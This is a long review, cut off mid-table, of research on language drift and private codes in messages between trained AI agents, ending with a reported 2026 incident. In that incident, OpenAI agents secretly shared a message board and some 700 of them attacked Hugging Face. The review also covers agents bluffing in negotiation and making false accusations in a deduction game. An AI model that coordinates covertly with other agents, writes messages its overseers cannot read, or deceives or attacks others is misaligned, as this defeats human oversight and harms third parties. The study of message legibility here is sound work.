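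The drawback of the fixed partner was that the agent partly learned to exploit that particular model. It beat the partner by 7.1 points to 4.2 on average, but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0. A version that also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation sometimes opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such words usually came at the end of the human dialogues, so the models predicted little further bargaining after them. A fixed partner therefore helps words keep their meaning only to the extent that it interprets them as people do.

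The press was more interested in the runs that went wrong. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reproduces an exchange in which one bot wrote "balls have zero" followed by "to me" eight times. After Fast Co. Design wrote about the bots in July 2017, other outlets reported that Facebook had shut them down in alarm. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) quotes a Sun headline, "Are machines taking over?" BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, reported that Facebook had only reprogrammed the bots. Mike Lewis explained, according to The Independent, that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* quotes his colleague Dhruv Batra on why the bots had drifted from English: "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

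IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* also repeated a claim that the bots worked faster without English. The paper does not report this, and writing "to me" eight times does not seem efficient.

### Codes invented from nothing

Other agents of the period started without any English. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, gave two agents symbols with no initial meaning. The answerer saw one of 64 objects, which differed in colour, shape and style. The questioner couldn't see the object but was told which two of these attributes to report. Each agent sent one symbol in each of two rounds, and both earned a reward if the final report was right. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

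| Symbols available (questioner, answerer) | Answerer's memory | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | kept | 100% | 25.6% | a pair of symbols names the whole object, and the answerer mostly ignores the questions |
| 3, 12 | kept | 100% | 38.5% | the second answer has no meaning without the first |
| 3, 4 | erased after each round | 100% | 74.4% | each question symbol asks for one attribute, and each answer gives its value |

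A person could write down only the last code as a short dictionary. The agents found it because they had few symbols and because the answerer, with no memory, couldn't give a symbol different meanings in different rounds. All three codes earned full reward in training, as did all 24 codes in the pump game, so the reward didn't favor the readable one. The readable code did better only on new objects. Training that kept introducing new combinations might have favored it, but the experiment didn't test that.

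Invented codes can also be long. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) describes a speaker network that had to identify one of 1,000 inputs to a listener network in at most 30 symbols. Some inputs came up far more often than others. The most common inputs had the longest messages, whereas human languages tend to have short words for common things. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message was 29.4 symbols long, while the best possible code would have averaged 2.3. Common English words average 3.7 letters.

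Long messages cost the speaker nothing, and they helped the listener. Even before training, the long messages produced internal states in the listener that lay further apart, which made them easier to distinguish. Much of the length came from repeating one symbol, somewhat like the Facebook bot's "to me". Chaabouni and colleagues then added a cost for length to the quantity that training minimizes:

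$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,|m|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the listener's error, $|m|$ is the number of symbols in the message and $\alpha$ sets the cost of each one. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the average length fell to 7.2 and common inputs got the shortest messages. If the researchers set $\alpha$ too high, the networks never learned to communicate. So a reward for success didn't lead to compression by itself, and anyone who predicts that agents will shorten their messages has to say what makes length costly.

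*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) tested whether agents trained separately on the same task develop compatible codes. In the task, an aerial observer can see which of four sectors holds a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The observer sends the vehicle one of four symbols at each step. The researchers trained 25 pairs that differed only in random seed, then tested each observer with every other pair's vehicle, for 600 combinations. Agents from the same pair succeeded 98.0% of the time. Agents from different pairs succeeded 14.4% of the time, which was worse than the 24.2% success rate of a scripted vehicle that received no messages.

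Translating one pair's symbols into another's recovered less than a quarter of the lost success, even with the best mapping the researchers could construct, so the pairs weren't merely using different symbols for the same four meanings. One likely reason the translation fell short is that the symbols carried information about which way the vehicle needed to steer as well as about sectors.

Learning a code from scratch was also hard. In another task, two robot arms moved a bar, and only one arm had information about the target. The learned code did no better than silence, although a hand-written code with the same four symbols succeeded 93.6% of the time. Learned codes reached 85.7% when training began with a receiver that already understood the hand-written code, compared with 56.2% from scratch. The runs that reached 85.7% also began with trained movements and had twice as much training,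 so the comparison overstates how much the receiver's understanding helped.

### English under pressure

To measure drift, an experiment needs agents that start with a human language and a known correct wording for their messages. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) used translation. One agent translated a French picture caption into English, and a second agent, which saw only the English, translated it into German. Both had already learned to translate by training on other texts, so the messages between them started out as English.

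The second agent learned to produce the correct German from whatever English it received. The first agent's reward was the log probability that the second agent assigned to the correct German. Nothing scored the English during training, but the captions also existed in English, so the researchers could check it afterwards using BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a reference.

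They also tried adding two terms to the first agent's reward:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{De} \mid \text{En}) + \beta_{LM} \log p_{LM}(\text{En}) + \beta_G \log p_G(\text{Img} \mid \text{En})$$

The first term is the original reward. The second is higher when a separate language model scores the message as plausible English. The third is higher when an image-retrieval model can match the message to the picture the caption describes.

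| Training | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original translation training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, original reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with the picture term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with the language-model term | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both, with both terms | 24.75 | 28.08 |

The third row is the clearest early case of language drift. The quality of the English fell by more than half while the German improved by about 8 points. But the second row shows that about 6 of those points did not require any change in the English, because the German agent could adapt to the captions by itself.

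The last rows are more surprising, because holding the messages closer to English also improved the German. Sullivan and Koller prove in their third theorem that any limit on drift lowers the maximum possible reward, but these agents were far below that maximum. Lee and colleagues think the constraints helped by narrowing the range of codes the agents had to search. Drift in this game was thus mostly a by-product of training and contributed little to success.

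The damaged messages looked much like strange reasoning traces. The agents dropped small words and repeated others. A caption about an old man in a black jacket became "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", with "table" repeated several more times. The German agent still wrote about an older man but gave him a black shirt instead of a jacket, so it may have been guessing part of the time. The English messages grew so long that the researchers had to cap their length.

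One model also gave an ordinary word a new sense. It used "punk" in 15 of the 35 development captions whose English reference contained "child". Nothing in its training text linked the two words, yet the German in the examples Lee and colleagues print correctly uses *Kind*. We would expect this from the pump game when the receiver learns along with the sender. The language-model term didn't fully stop such changes, since "punk" is a valid English word. The researchers saw no such changes when they also added the picture term.

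### Fluent messages with private meanings

A message can thus drift in meaning while its grammar stays intact. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three types of drift:

- Structural drift damages fluency or grammar, as in "it is camping camping".
- Semantic drift makes a message false or inaccurate as a description, as when an agent used "tree" for the ground.
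- Pragmatic drift makes the partner interpret a message differently from how a person would, even if the message is fluent and true.

Researchers used a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener picks the scene the speaker means. They trained the speaker and listener together, then gave the same speaker's messages to people. Random guessing would pick the right scene 50% of the time.

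| How the speaker learned | Training partner picks correctly | People pick correctly |
|---|---|---|
| From reward alone, with no English | 98% | 50% |
| From human captions, with no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a reference penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions, then reward only for choosing among 20 drafts | 83% | 86% |

Training for reward made the caption-trained speaker more useful to its partner but less useful to people. The reference penalty restored most of the grammar but reversed less than half of the drop in human understanding. The speaker in the last row kept its caption model frozen and learned only which of its drafts to send, and people understood it better than the speaker that received no reward.

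The most worrying result comes from a test in which the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only the part of the speaker that chose captions, people picked the target scene slightly more often than the partner agent did, at 92% against 88%. When training could also change how both agents processed images, the partner reached 96% and people fell to 88%. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so people could only guess, but the partner picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents might have been using the phrase to mean a yellow hat, or even a darker image.

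The gap is only 8 points, and most messages still worked for people. But neither of the terms Lee and colleagues added would be likely to detect this drift, because "Mike has a hat" is plausible English and fits the picture. Detecting it requires comparing what the partner does with what a person would do.

Replacing the co-trained listener with a fixed one helped some speakers. People understood the speaker with the reference penalty 75% of the time, up from 69% with the co-trained listener. The fixed listener interpreted it correctly 81% of the time, so, as with the Facebook bots, some of what the speaker learned worked only with the model standing in for people.

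### Learning again from a less drifted copy

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeated the translation game with a different training method and got the same kind of drift. German rose from 15.68 to 27.11 while English fell from 29.39 to 14.5. They tried to prevent this with a method based on a theory of how languages pass between human generations:

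1. Copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher with its partner for reward, for 4,000 steps.
3. Have the teacher translate a sample of sentences, and train the student to imitate the results for only 200 steps.
4. Let the receiver adjust to the student, then start again.

The idea is that a learner with little time picks up regular patterns more easily than quirks, so the student gets much of the teacher's skill at the task and less of its strange wording. After most rounds, the student's English scored as more natural than the teacher's under a separate language model. The final scores were 28.29 for German and 29.4 for English, so performance on the task improved with no measured loss of English.

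A simpler method, mixing ordinary translation examples into the reward training, did nearly as well, scoring 27.35 and 29.73. Giving those examples more weight improved the English further but lowered the German score by almost 3 points, while giving them less weight let the English drift. Later the same year, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reported weaknesses in both methods and combined them. Training with mixed-in examples could collapse at a late stage, and the teacher-and-student method fitted human text less well.

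Neither method removed the tendency to drift. When Lu and colleagues stopped the teacher-and-student rounds partway through and continued with ordinary reward training, the English immediately got worse while the German kept improving. Adding a KL penalty towards a language model of picture captions left both scores worse than using no penalty. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the part of the penalty that rewards variety in the messages. A similar penalty had helped Lazaridou and colleagues' speaker, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the details.

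### What carries over to pretrained language models

The amount of drift in these earlier agents doesn't carry over to large language models. The Facebook bots learned English from roughly 290,000 words of haggling, about three novels' worth. A network trained on so few examples of a word can easily lose the word's meaning, so some of the drift was probably forgetting rather than a new code. Lu and colleagues' agents, for instance, wrote "cfighting" when they met rare words. A large language model has been trained on most words in a vast number of contexts, so a few thousand updates should do less damage.

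The early agents also had only one task, so if "punk" came to mean a child, no other task suffered. A large model also learns to answer people, which should keep the meanings of its words more stable than training on one narrow game would. The preference for long messages may not carry over either, because Chaabouni and colleagues tested only recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.

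The codes that agents learned from scratch are the weakest guide to what language models will do, because language models already share a working code. The translation and picture games are more relevant because their agents started with a human language and still moved away from it.

Agents trained together can still earn full reward with private meanings, as in the pump game, whatever the size of their networks. Better English may even make pragmatic drift easier. A speaker that picked from at most five human captions could already convey something to its partner that people missed, and a large model can choose from far more fluent, true sentences.

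## What happens to messages when large language models are trained together?

Large language models should be harder to push away from English than the small networks in the earlier experiments. A few research groups have trained such models to talk to each other for reward. In one project, the messages still turned into nonsense within a few rounds of training, but the messages published from several others are in ordinary or abbreviated English.

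### Random tokens in a game of deduction

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) taught models to play a text version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates and one imposter move between rooms. The crewmates try to finish tasks while the imposter tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, each survivor speaks twice, in at most 20 tokens, and then they vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by ejecting the imposter or by finishing every task.

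The players were versions of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Crewmates earned 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with extra reward for finished tasks. Between messages, the game asked each living crewmate whom it would vote for, and training taught it to name the true imposter. Each message also earned its speaker

$$r = B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}$$

where $B$ is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter. If a message raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.5 for two crewmates and changes nobody else's mind, the speaker earns 0.4.

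None of these rewards depends on whether a message is in English. A penalty for diverging from the original RWKV model was meant to keep the messages in English. When the penalty was too weak, every model trained with reinforcement learning switched from English to random tokens in the discussions after a few iterations and stopped improving at the game. Sarkar and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 0.05 after careful tuning, but they don't report which lower weights failed.

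This looks like a breakdown rather than a private code. If the crewmates had been using a code to name the imposter, their votes should have become more accurate and they should have won more games. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, the German kept improving while the English decayed, but the crewmates' English decayed with no such gain. The evidence isn't conclusive, because crewmates can also win by finishing tasks, and nobody shuffled the random tokens to see whether play got worse. Still, if the tokens were a code, it can't have been a very good one, because the team didn't improve.

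Another failure in the same project shows how useless tokens can get into messages. Each action in the game, such as going north, had its own token. The same weights produced both actions and messages, so rewarding the models for good actions made these tokens more likely everywhere, and the models began to write them in discussions too. Sarkar and colleagues fixed this by also training the models to predict what they would observe next, which preserved their general ability with language.

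### A convention of silence

When all the crewmates learned at the same time, they sometimes found a convention that did carry information. On their turns to speak, they wrote only line breaks. The imposter didn't know the convention and spoke, so the crewmates voted out whoever had spoken. The crewmates also learned to wait in the starting room, where they would either witness the murder or see who left. With these strategies, they won nearly every game in the first round of training, before the imposter could adapt.

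The silence was a private code, because the crewmates could tell from it who was on their side, while an outsider would have learned nothing. The agents could also reach it more easily than the swapped words in the pump game, where they had to pass through a stage of misunderstanding each other. If three crewmates and the imposter are still alive, a crewmate that votes at random among the other three is right a third of the time. If one of the other crewmates goes quiet, voting for a player who speaks is right half the time, and if both go quiet it is right every time. Each step towards silence helps, provided the crewmates weren't saying much of use in the first place, and the untrained model's messages were mostly unfocused.

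Sarkar and colleagues stopped this by freezing one crewmate, which kept talking and didn't learn the convention. Two players now spoke, so the other crewmates could no longer use the rule to distinguish the imposter from the frozen crewmate. Freezing one member of a team of four was enough, at least for a convention this simple.

With all the fixes in place, the crewmates won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's own rewards. Their messages are in English, and the most common kind is a plain accusation such as "The Imposter is Player Green." Many of the supporting statements are false. In one published game, Yellow announces that Orange has killed Red. Red is alive and taking part in the discussion, but Orange is the imposter, and the others vote Orange out.

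The speaking reward allows this because it measures only whether the other players move towards the right suspect. Sarkar and colleagues found that naming a player at all makes the others more likely to vote against that player. A report that Orange killed someone can therefore mean "vote for Orange", whether or not the killing happened. Lazaridou and colleagues would call this semantic drift, since the sentence is fluent but inaccurate. The false reports may also arise simply because small models are bad at recalling what they saw, and Sarkar and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, someone who took the log as a factual account would get the facts wrong.

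### Paying for short messages

The crewmates had a cap on message length but no reason to stay below it. *Optima* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) penalised agents for every token. One Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters played both agents. In some tasks each agent held part of the text needed to answer a question, and in others one agent solved a problem while the other criticised the solution.

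The model held several conversations about each question, and a formula scored each conversation as a whole:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda_{\text{token}} R_{\text{token}} + \lambda_{\text{loss}} \frac{1}{R_{\text{loss}}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the score for the answer. $R_{\text{token}}$ is the conversation's length divided by that of the longest conversation about the same question. $R_{\text{loss}}$ measures how improbable the text is under the original Llama. It uses the value for the least probable message, so one garbled message can ruin a conversation's score. The two $\lambda$ coefficients set how much length and readability count. On the tasks with divided texts, they were 0.6 and 1, respectively.

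Suppose two conversations both reach the right answer, and the longest conversation in the batch has 100 tokens. The first uses 50 tokens and has a loss of 2, so it scores 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2. The second uses 20 tokens but has a loss of 4, so it scores 1 − 0.12 + 0.25 = 1.13. The longer, more natural conversation scores higher. Without the readability term, the scores would be 0.7 and 0.88, and the terse one would score higher.

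The researchers then trained the model on the best conversations and repeated the cycle. One version learned to imitate those conversations, as in supervised fine-tuning. Another learned from pairs of messages, with training that made the better message more likely and the worse one less likely. The table shows results for a version that alternated the two methods. The first two columns are for questions that need facts from two documents, scored by how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The next two are for multiple-choice science questions.

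| | Document questions: score | Tokens | Science questions: % correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, debating in ordinary language | 25.9 | 544 | 71.4 | 478 |
| Untrained, told to use concise formats | 24.7 | 118 | 60.2 | 221 |
| Trained with the full reward | 74.2 | 55 | 77.1 | 88 |
| Trained without the token cost | 63.5 | 220 | 76.9 | 355 |
| Trained without the readability term | 66.7 | 38 | 76.3 | 63 |

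On the document questions, the trained agents used a tenth as many tokens as the ordinary debate and scored nearly three times as high. The instructions in their prompt alone account for most of the drop in tokens. The researchers had told the agents in the prompt that natural language was for people, and that using too many tokens could kill the device they ran on. In most tasks, the first round of training also taught the model to use formats such as lists and JSON, a notation for structured data. The researchers had asked GPT-4 to suggest formats and had thrown out unsuitable ones, including Morse code and binary. So people had chosen much of the style before the reward began to select for it.

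The published messages show what the readability term changed. In one example, the agents have to work out which of two films came out more recently. With the term, the first agent sends a small table with its film's title and the year 1968, and the second replies with a matching table for the other film and 2011. Without the term, the first agent sends only "1968" and its answer, and the second sends "2011" and the same answer. Anyone who has the question and the documents can still work out what the numbers mean. The first agent gives its answer before it receives the second film's date, so it is probably guessing.

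In a science question about what changes the Earth's surface most slowly, the agents trained without the readability term settle on volcanoes. With the term, the first agent also starts with volcanoes but explains its reasoning in full. The second agent objects and suggests wind, and they agree on that. Chen, Yuan and colleagues conclude that very short reasoning made mistakes harder for a partner to catch. Removing the term lowered the score in all six of their comparisons, by 0.1 to 7.5 points.

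Penalizing token use produced messages that left out context but showed no sign of new meanings. However, the experiment wasn't well suited to finding any. The readability term measures how likely a message is under the original model, so it wouldn't flag a common phrase used with a private meaning. In the science and mathematics tasks, each stage of imitation also started again from the original Llama, which gave oddities less chance to build up in the weights. The same model always read the messages, so the experiment didn't test whether a person or another model would understand them equally well.

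Brevity can also come from conventions that two partners set up during a conversation. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes models trained for repeated reference games, in which a speaker describes an image so that its partner can identify it. People who play this game use fewer words and understand each other better as the rounds go on. A speaker might begin with "the figure like a dancer with one arm raised" and end with "dancer". Earlier studies found that language models used about as many words in late rounds as in early ones. The researchers simulated games between a speaker model and a listener model and trained speakers on the results. The trained speakers shortened their descriptions when they played with human partners.

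These speakers learned how to form conventions with a partner. The conventions are not in the weights, so the speakers start from ordinary language with each new partner. An overseer with the full conversation can see where "dancer" came from, but one who sees only the last few messages may not be able to. The earlier finding that models don't shorten their references may be out of date, given complaints that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable coin terms during long tasks and never explain them.

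### Paying for information

A reward can also make messages longer. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoSIR, a method that rewards agents for telling each other useful facts. Two to four agents have to choose the best of four options. Each option has five ratings of −1, 0 or 1, and the best option has the highest total. No agent sees all the ratings, so they have to share the ones they have and ask for the ones they're missing. One model plays every agent, and the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B this way.

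The value of a message depends on a quantity called team surprisal:

$$\Phi = -\sum_{i} \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

Here $y^*$ is the best option, $K_i$ is what agent $i$ knows, and $P$ is the probability that an ideal reasoner with that knowledge would give to $y^*$. If a rating raises this probability from a quarter to a half for each of two listeners, the total surprisal falls by two bits. The speaker earns a reward proportional to this drop if the rating is true and the speaker had grounds for it. Repeating a rating that everyone knows earns no reward and incurs a small penalty. Agents also earn rewards for useful requests and for private answers that make good use of what they have heard.

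To compute these rewards, the training program uses a fixed copy of the original Qwen3-8B and a set of rules to extract the ratings and requests from every message. A rating that isn't extracted earns nothing. The listeners' rewards also depend on what was extracted. If the agents came to use "Well" at the start of a message to mean that option B is best, a listener who picked B for that reason would earn only the probability that the extracted ratings gave to B. A private code would therefore bring no extra reward, even if listeners understood it perfectly.

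Chen, Lin and colleagues added two more restraints. They applied a reference penalty to tokens that receive no direct credit, such as the filler around a rating. They also had the models practise reproducing their original answers to about 2,500 general prompts in each round of training. Training lasted only three rounds of 60 games, so the wording had little time to drift.

The messages printed in the paper are in plain English. In one test, four agents choose a warehouse for relief supplies after a storm, and each knows something the others don't. Before training, two of them never mention their facts, and the team picks a warehouse that has lost half its roof. After training, one agent reports that lightning has destroyed the generator at the favourite site, another reports that a different warehouse has all its staff, and the team picks the right one. In another test, an agent miscounts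 the words in its list, but it has copied the list out, and a teammate corrects the count.

Two of the paper's measurements give indirect evidence about legibility, which it doesn't measure. The first is the rate at which agents shared facts. A fact counts as shared when at least 60% of its content words appear in a message from the agent that held it. For Qwen3-8B, this rate rose from 68.5% to 74.3% on the set of tests that includes the warehouse, so the agents were using the facts' ordinary words slightly more than before. For the second, GPT-5-mini labelled teamwork failures in the conversations. It found coordination failures in 62.0% of conversations after training, down from 67.8%. Messages that an outside model couldn't follow would probably have raised that figure.

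For the question of what outcome reward does to messages, the most useful part of the study is its comparison group. The researchers trained the same three models in the same environment but rewarded only the team's final result. These agents had no reader to satisfy, so using "Well" to mean option B would have paid. The paper gives their total scores on seven collaboration tests, each out of 100:

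| | Untrained | Trained on outcome only | Trained with CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.6 | 363.7 | 384.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.2 | 334.9 | 357.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 208.0 | 211.1 | 235.9 |

The paper includes none of the models' messages and doesn't describe their style. Two of the three models improved very little, so reading the messages might show only that little had changed. Outcome reward was a weak training signal here, at least over so few games. A final result gives little information about which of a dozen messages helped, and the same problem would make models slower to learn a useful code.

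### Bargaining with a fixed partner

In the negotiation studies only one side learns, so changes in its wording have to work on a partner that doesn't change. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to haggle over Amazon products with a fixed copy of the same model, Qwen3-30B. With a budget of $B$, a cost to the seller of $C$ and a final price of $P$, the buyer's reward is

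$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

The buyer gets 0 if there is no deal, and −1 if it offers more than its budget or breaks the required format. Training used no reference penalty and ran for 60 iterations of 512 negotiations each.

The one published negotiation by the trained buyer is in ordinary English. The buyer has a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that lists at $70 and cost the seller $23.24. Before training, the buyer opens at $50, then offers $56 and says this is its maximum. After training, it opens at $10 with "I'm really tight on budget", moves to $25, and gets the bottle for $30 after saying "I can go no higher." Its reward rises from 0 to about 0.79. The private reasoning it writes before each message is also readable, although nothing in the reward required the reasoning or the messages to be readable.

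The buyer's last claim is false, since it could have gone 26 dollars higher. As with the crewmates, the reward left the English intact but made the statements less reliable. An overseer could easily read "I can go no higher" but would need to know the buyer's budget to recognize the bluff.

An agent trained against a fixed partner may learn tricks that work only on that partner, as the Facebook bots did. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the buyer against GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training. The buyer's average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41, but GPT-5.4 was a tougher seller for everyone, and it earned only 0.18 as a buyer itself. What the trained buyer had learned didn't depend on a seller that shared its private meanings.

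The buyer's gains may not have depended much on words. Each turn has a separate field for the price, and a buyer that opens at 10 dollars instead of 50 will often pay less whatever it says. Liu and colleagues credit persuasion for the later gains. Between iterations 12 and 20, very low opening offers led to deadlock, but after iteration 30 the buyer lowered its opening offers again and still closed about 90% of the possible deals. Something other than the opening price had improved, but that could be the timing of later offers. The paper doesn't report results for a buyer that sends only prices.

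*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) separates talk from prices even more strictly. Its agents make and accept offers through software commands and send messages through a separate command. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on synthetic negotiations, then trained them by reinforcement learning against a fixed frontier model. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the share of the gains that the agents captured but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning brought the number of deals back up but reduced the agents' share somewhat. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to how the reward was set up.

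Putting the price in its own field makes scoring reliable, but it also leaves less for the messages to convey. A strange message is then less likely to cause a misunderstanding, and agents have less to gain from a private code. Readable messages in such a system are therefore weaker evidence that agents would write readably if they had to put everything into their messages.

### Why did only one project lose its English?

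The crewmates' language collapsed under a weak reference penalty, while the negotiator had no penalty and kept writing English. The two projects differ in several other ways that could explain this:

| | Among Us crewmates | Price negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 30 billion |
| Learning rate (how large each update is) | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| Who reads the messages | mostly crewmates that are also learning | a fixed seller |
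| Starting model | trained to predict text | also trained to follow instructions |
| Cost of malformed output | none | −1 |

The negotiator kept its English with a fixed reader, as expected if a fixed reader keeps meanings stable. But it was also twenty times larger than the model whose messages collapsed into random tokens, and its updates were gentler, so it might have kept its English with a learning partner too. Large updates to a small model can also cause that kind of collapse without any partner. The silence convention is better evidence that co-training matters, because it appeared when all the crewmates learned together and freezing one of them removed it.

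Most of these projects aimed to improve scores, and their papers cover scores in detail but language only briefly. Sarkar and colleagues describe the loss of English in one short paragraph, in a list of failures they had already fixed. Another team might have fixed the same problem without mentioning it. Researchers also usually publish conversations chosen to show the method working, so the absence of strange messages from a paper is only weak evidence that there weren't any.

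Lazaridou and colleagues had people and the training partner read the same messages, but their experiment used small networks. Repeating it with large language models would settle more. Sarkar and colleagues, *Optima* and CoSIR all trained language models that could have been tested this way, but none reports doing so. The outcome-only agents from the CoSIR study would be the most informative to test, because they learned together and no reader checked their wording.

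## What do messages between working AI agents look like now?

Researchers who trained language models together published few of the models' messages. The richest public record of how working agents write to each other probably comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

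OpenAI then let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine what the agents had written. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board within five days. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces, so they could see what the agents wrote for themselves as well as for each other. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

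Wijk and colleagues were investigating an attack and didn't measure legibility. Their evidence about language consists of sample messages, explanations of terms, and footnotes about what they couldn't work out.

### One message, piece by piece

On the morning after the board started, a new agent wrote to an older one that had the same task. The message is one unbroken string, and these are its main parts:

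| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `zzASK` | this is a question |
| `PHASEONE[big]_TO_PHASEONE10841` | the sender and the receiver ("[big]" replaces a redacted part of the name) |
| `OS0829` | apparently the time, 08:29 |
| `EXACT_DUP` | the sender has exactly the same task as the receiver |
| `CAN_YOU_SHARE_PRIOR_FULL_NOTES` | a request for the receiver's notes |
| `WILL_CREDIT_AND_COLLAB` | an offer to give credit and work together |
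| `REPLY_zzANSWER_PHASEONE[big]` | the label to put on the reply, so that the sender can find it |

The meaning of "OS" is inferred from another message, tagged `OS2113`, which announced something its author had created at 21:13. Read with a key like this one, the first message is a polite request in English that leaves out the spaces and some of the small words.

Much of the style came from the channel. The agents stored each message as a directory name, which has a limited length and no room for paragraphs. They joined words with underscores because a web address turns each space into "%20". They put "zz" at the start of names so that those names would be listed first, since the tool they normally used to list the directories sorted them in reverse alphabetical order.

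The channel also allowed lower case, which many later messages used, including an apology with the words `I_accidentally_impersonated`. Agents on a separate board, which started a few hours earlier, also wrote in capitals but joined their words with hyphens. The agent that founded the main board didn't know about the other one, so the two groups may have started using capitals independently, perhaps because programmers often write the names of constants that way. But the surviving messages from the older board have no reliable dates, so one group could have copied the other.

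In May 2026, an agent left a note in a file, where it had more room and could use spaces and punctuation. OpenAI's report on the incident quotes the note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The difference between this note and the July messages suggests that the channel shaped the July messages, but the evidence is a single note, possibly from a different model or an earlier stage of training.

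The July record could allow a better comparison, because the agents also exchanged at least 5,855 files, which they split into fragments to fit the directory names. Most were compressed archives or code, but the investigators decoded 120 as plain text. If the agents wrote ordinary sentences in those files during the same days, the directory names would be the most likely reason for the strings on the board. Wijk and colleagues looked inside only a small share of the files and don't compare their language with the board's.

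### Words the agents came to share

Some terms appear again and again on the board. The investigators could explain most of them:

| Term | Meaning on the board | Relation to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| poisoned | has already seen the answer in a way that the agent expects the scorer to reject | close to "tainted", as of evidence |
| causal | checks how an agent got its answer as well as whether it is right | a narrower sense of the usual word |
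| HOLD | wait, or leave this alone | the usual sense |
| VETO | do not go ahead with this proposal | the usual sense |
| oracle | probably the information that an experiment would give the group | close to a term in computing |

These words had steadier meanings than o3's "vantage" or "marinade", and agents acted on them. When one agent asked for consent to email a stranger about access to a dataset, another vetoed the email, and the first wrote in its trace, "Clear VETO, do not email." Agents sometimes ignored a HOLD, but nothing in the published cases suggests that they misread it.

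OpenAI was testing these agents rather than training them, so a convention that first appeared during those days had to spread through reading. Wijk and colleagues traced how this happened with mailboxes, directories where an agent collects messages sent to it. The first agent to create one announced it on the board, but no one used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently and posted instructions for leaving replies in its mailbox. It used the main board to write to an agent that had no mailbox. Hours later, another agent saw a mailbox and copied the idea because a small directory would be easier to search. Its own mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

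The mailbox agents announced their new convention openly, like agents in the pump game that agree on a change in English, and left the announcements where the investigators could find them.

The shared words also appear in the agents' private reasoning. One agent, for example, wrote in its trace, "We just poisoned ourselves". An agent that joined late presumably saw such words on the board first, so the messages there would have influenced its traces. Messages and traces can therefore resemble each other because either one influenced the other.

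### Four reasons why messages are hard to read

One agent named itself "PHASEONE" after its task. Until their third visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. At first they also weren't sure that each name always referred to the same agent.

The investigators found individual entries hard to interpret without a lot of context. There was so much text that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it, using about $400,000 worth of credits. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand too, and it made mistakes that they took some time to notice.

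The investigators had similar trouble with the reasoning traces. OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty raw excerpts, so they paraphrased the others and put angle brackets around any part whose meaning they couldn't determine. They withheld one excerpt because a paraphrase would have suggested too much certainty. They also say they don't know what one agent meant in a message by two phrases, which they render as "binding the forge" and "evaling expected leak".

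At least four causes can make such text hard to read, and they call for different remedies:

| Cause | Example | What would help the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Channel format | words joined by underscores | restoring the spaces and explaining the tags |
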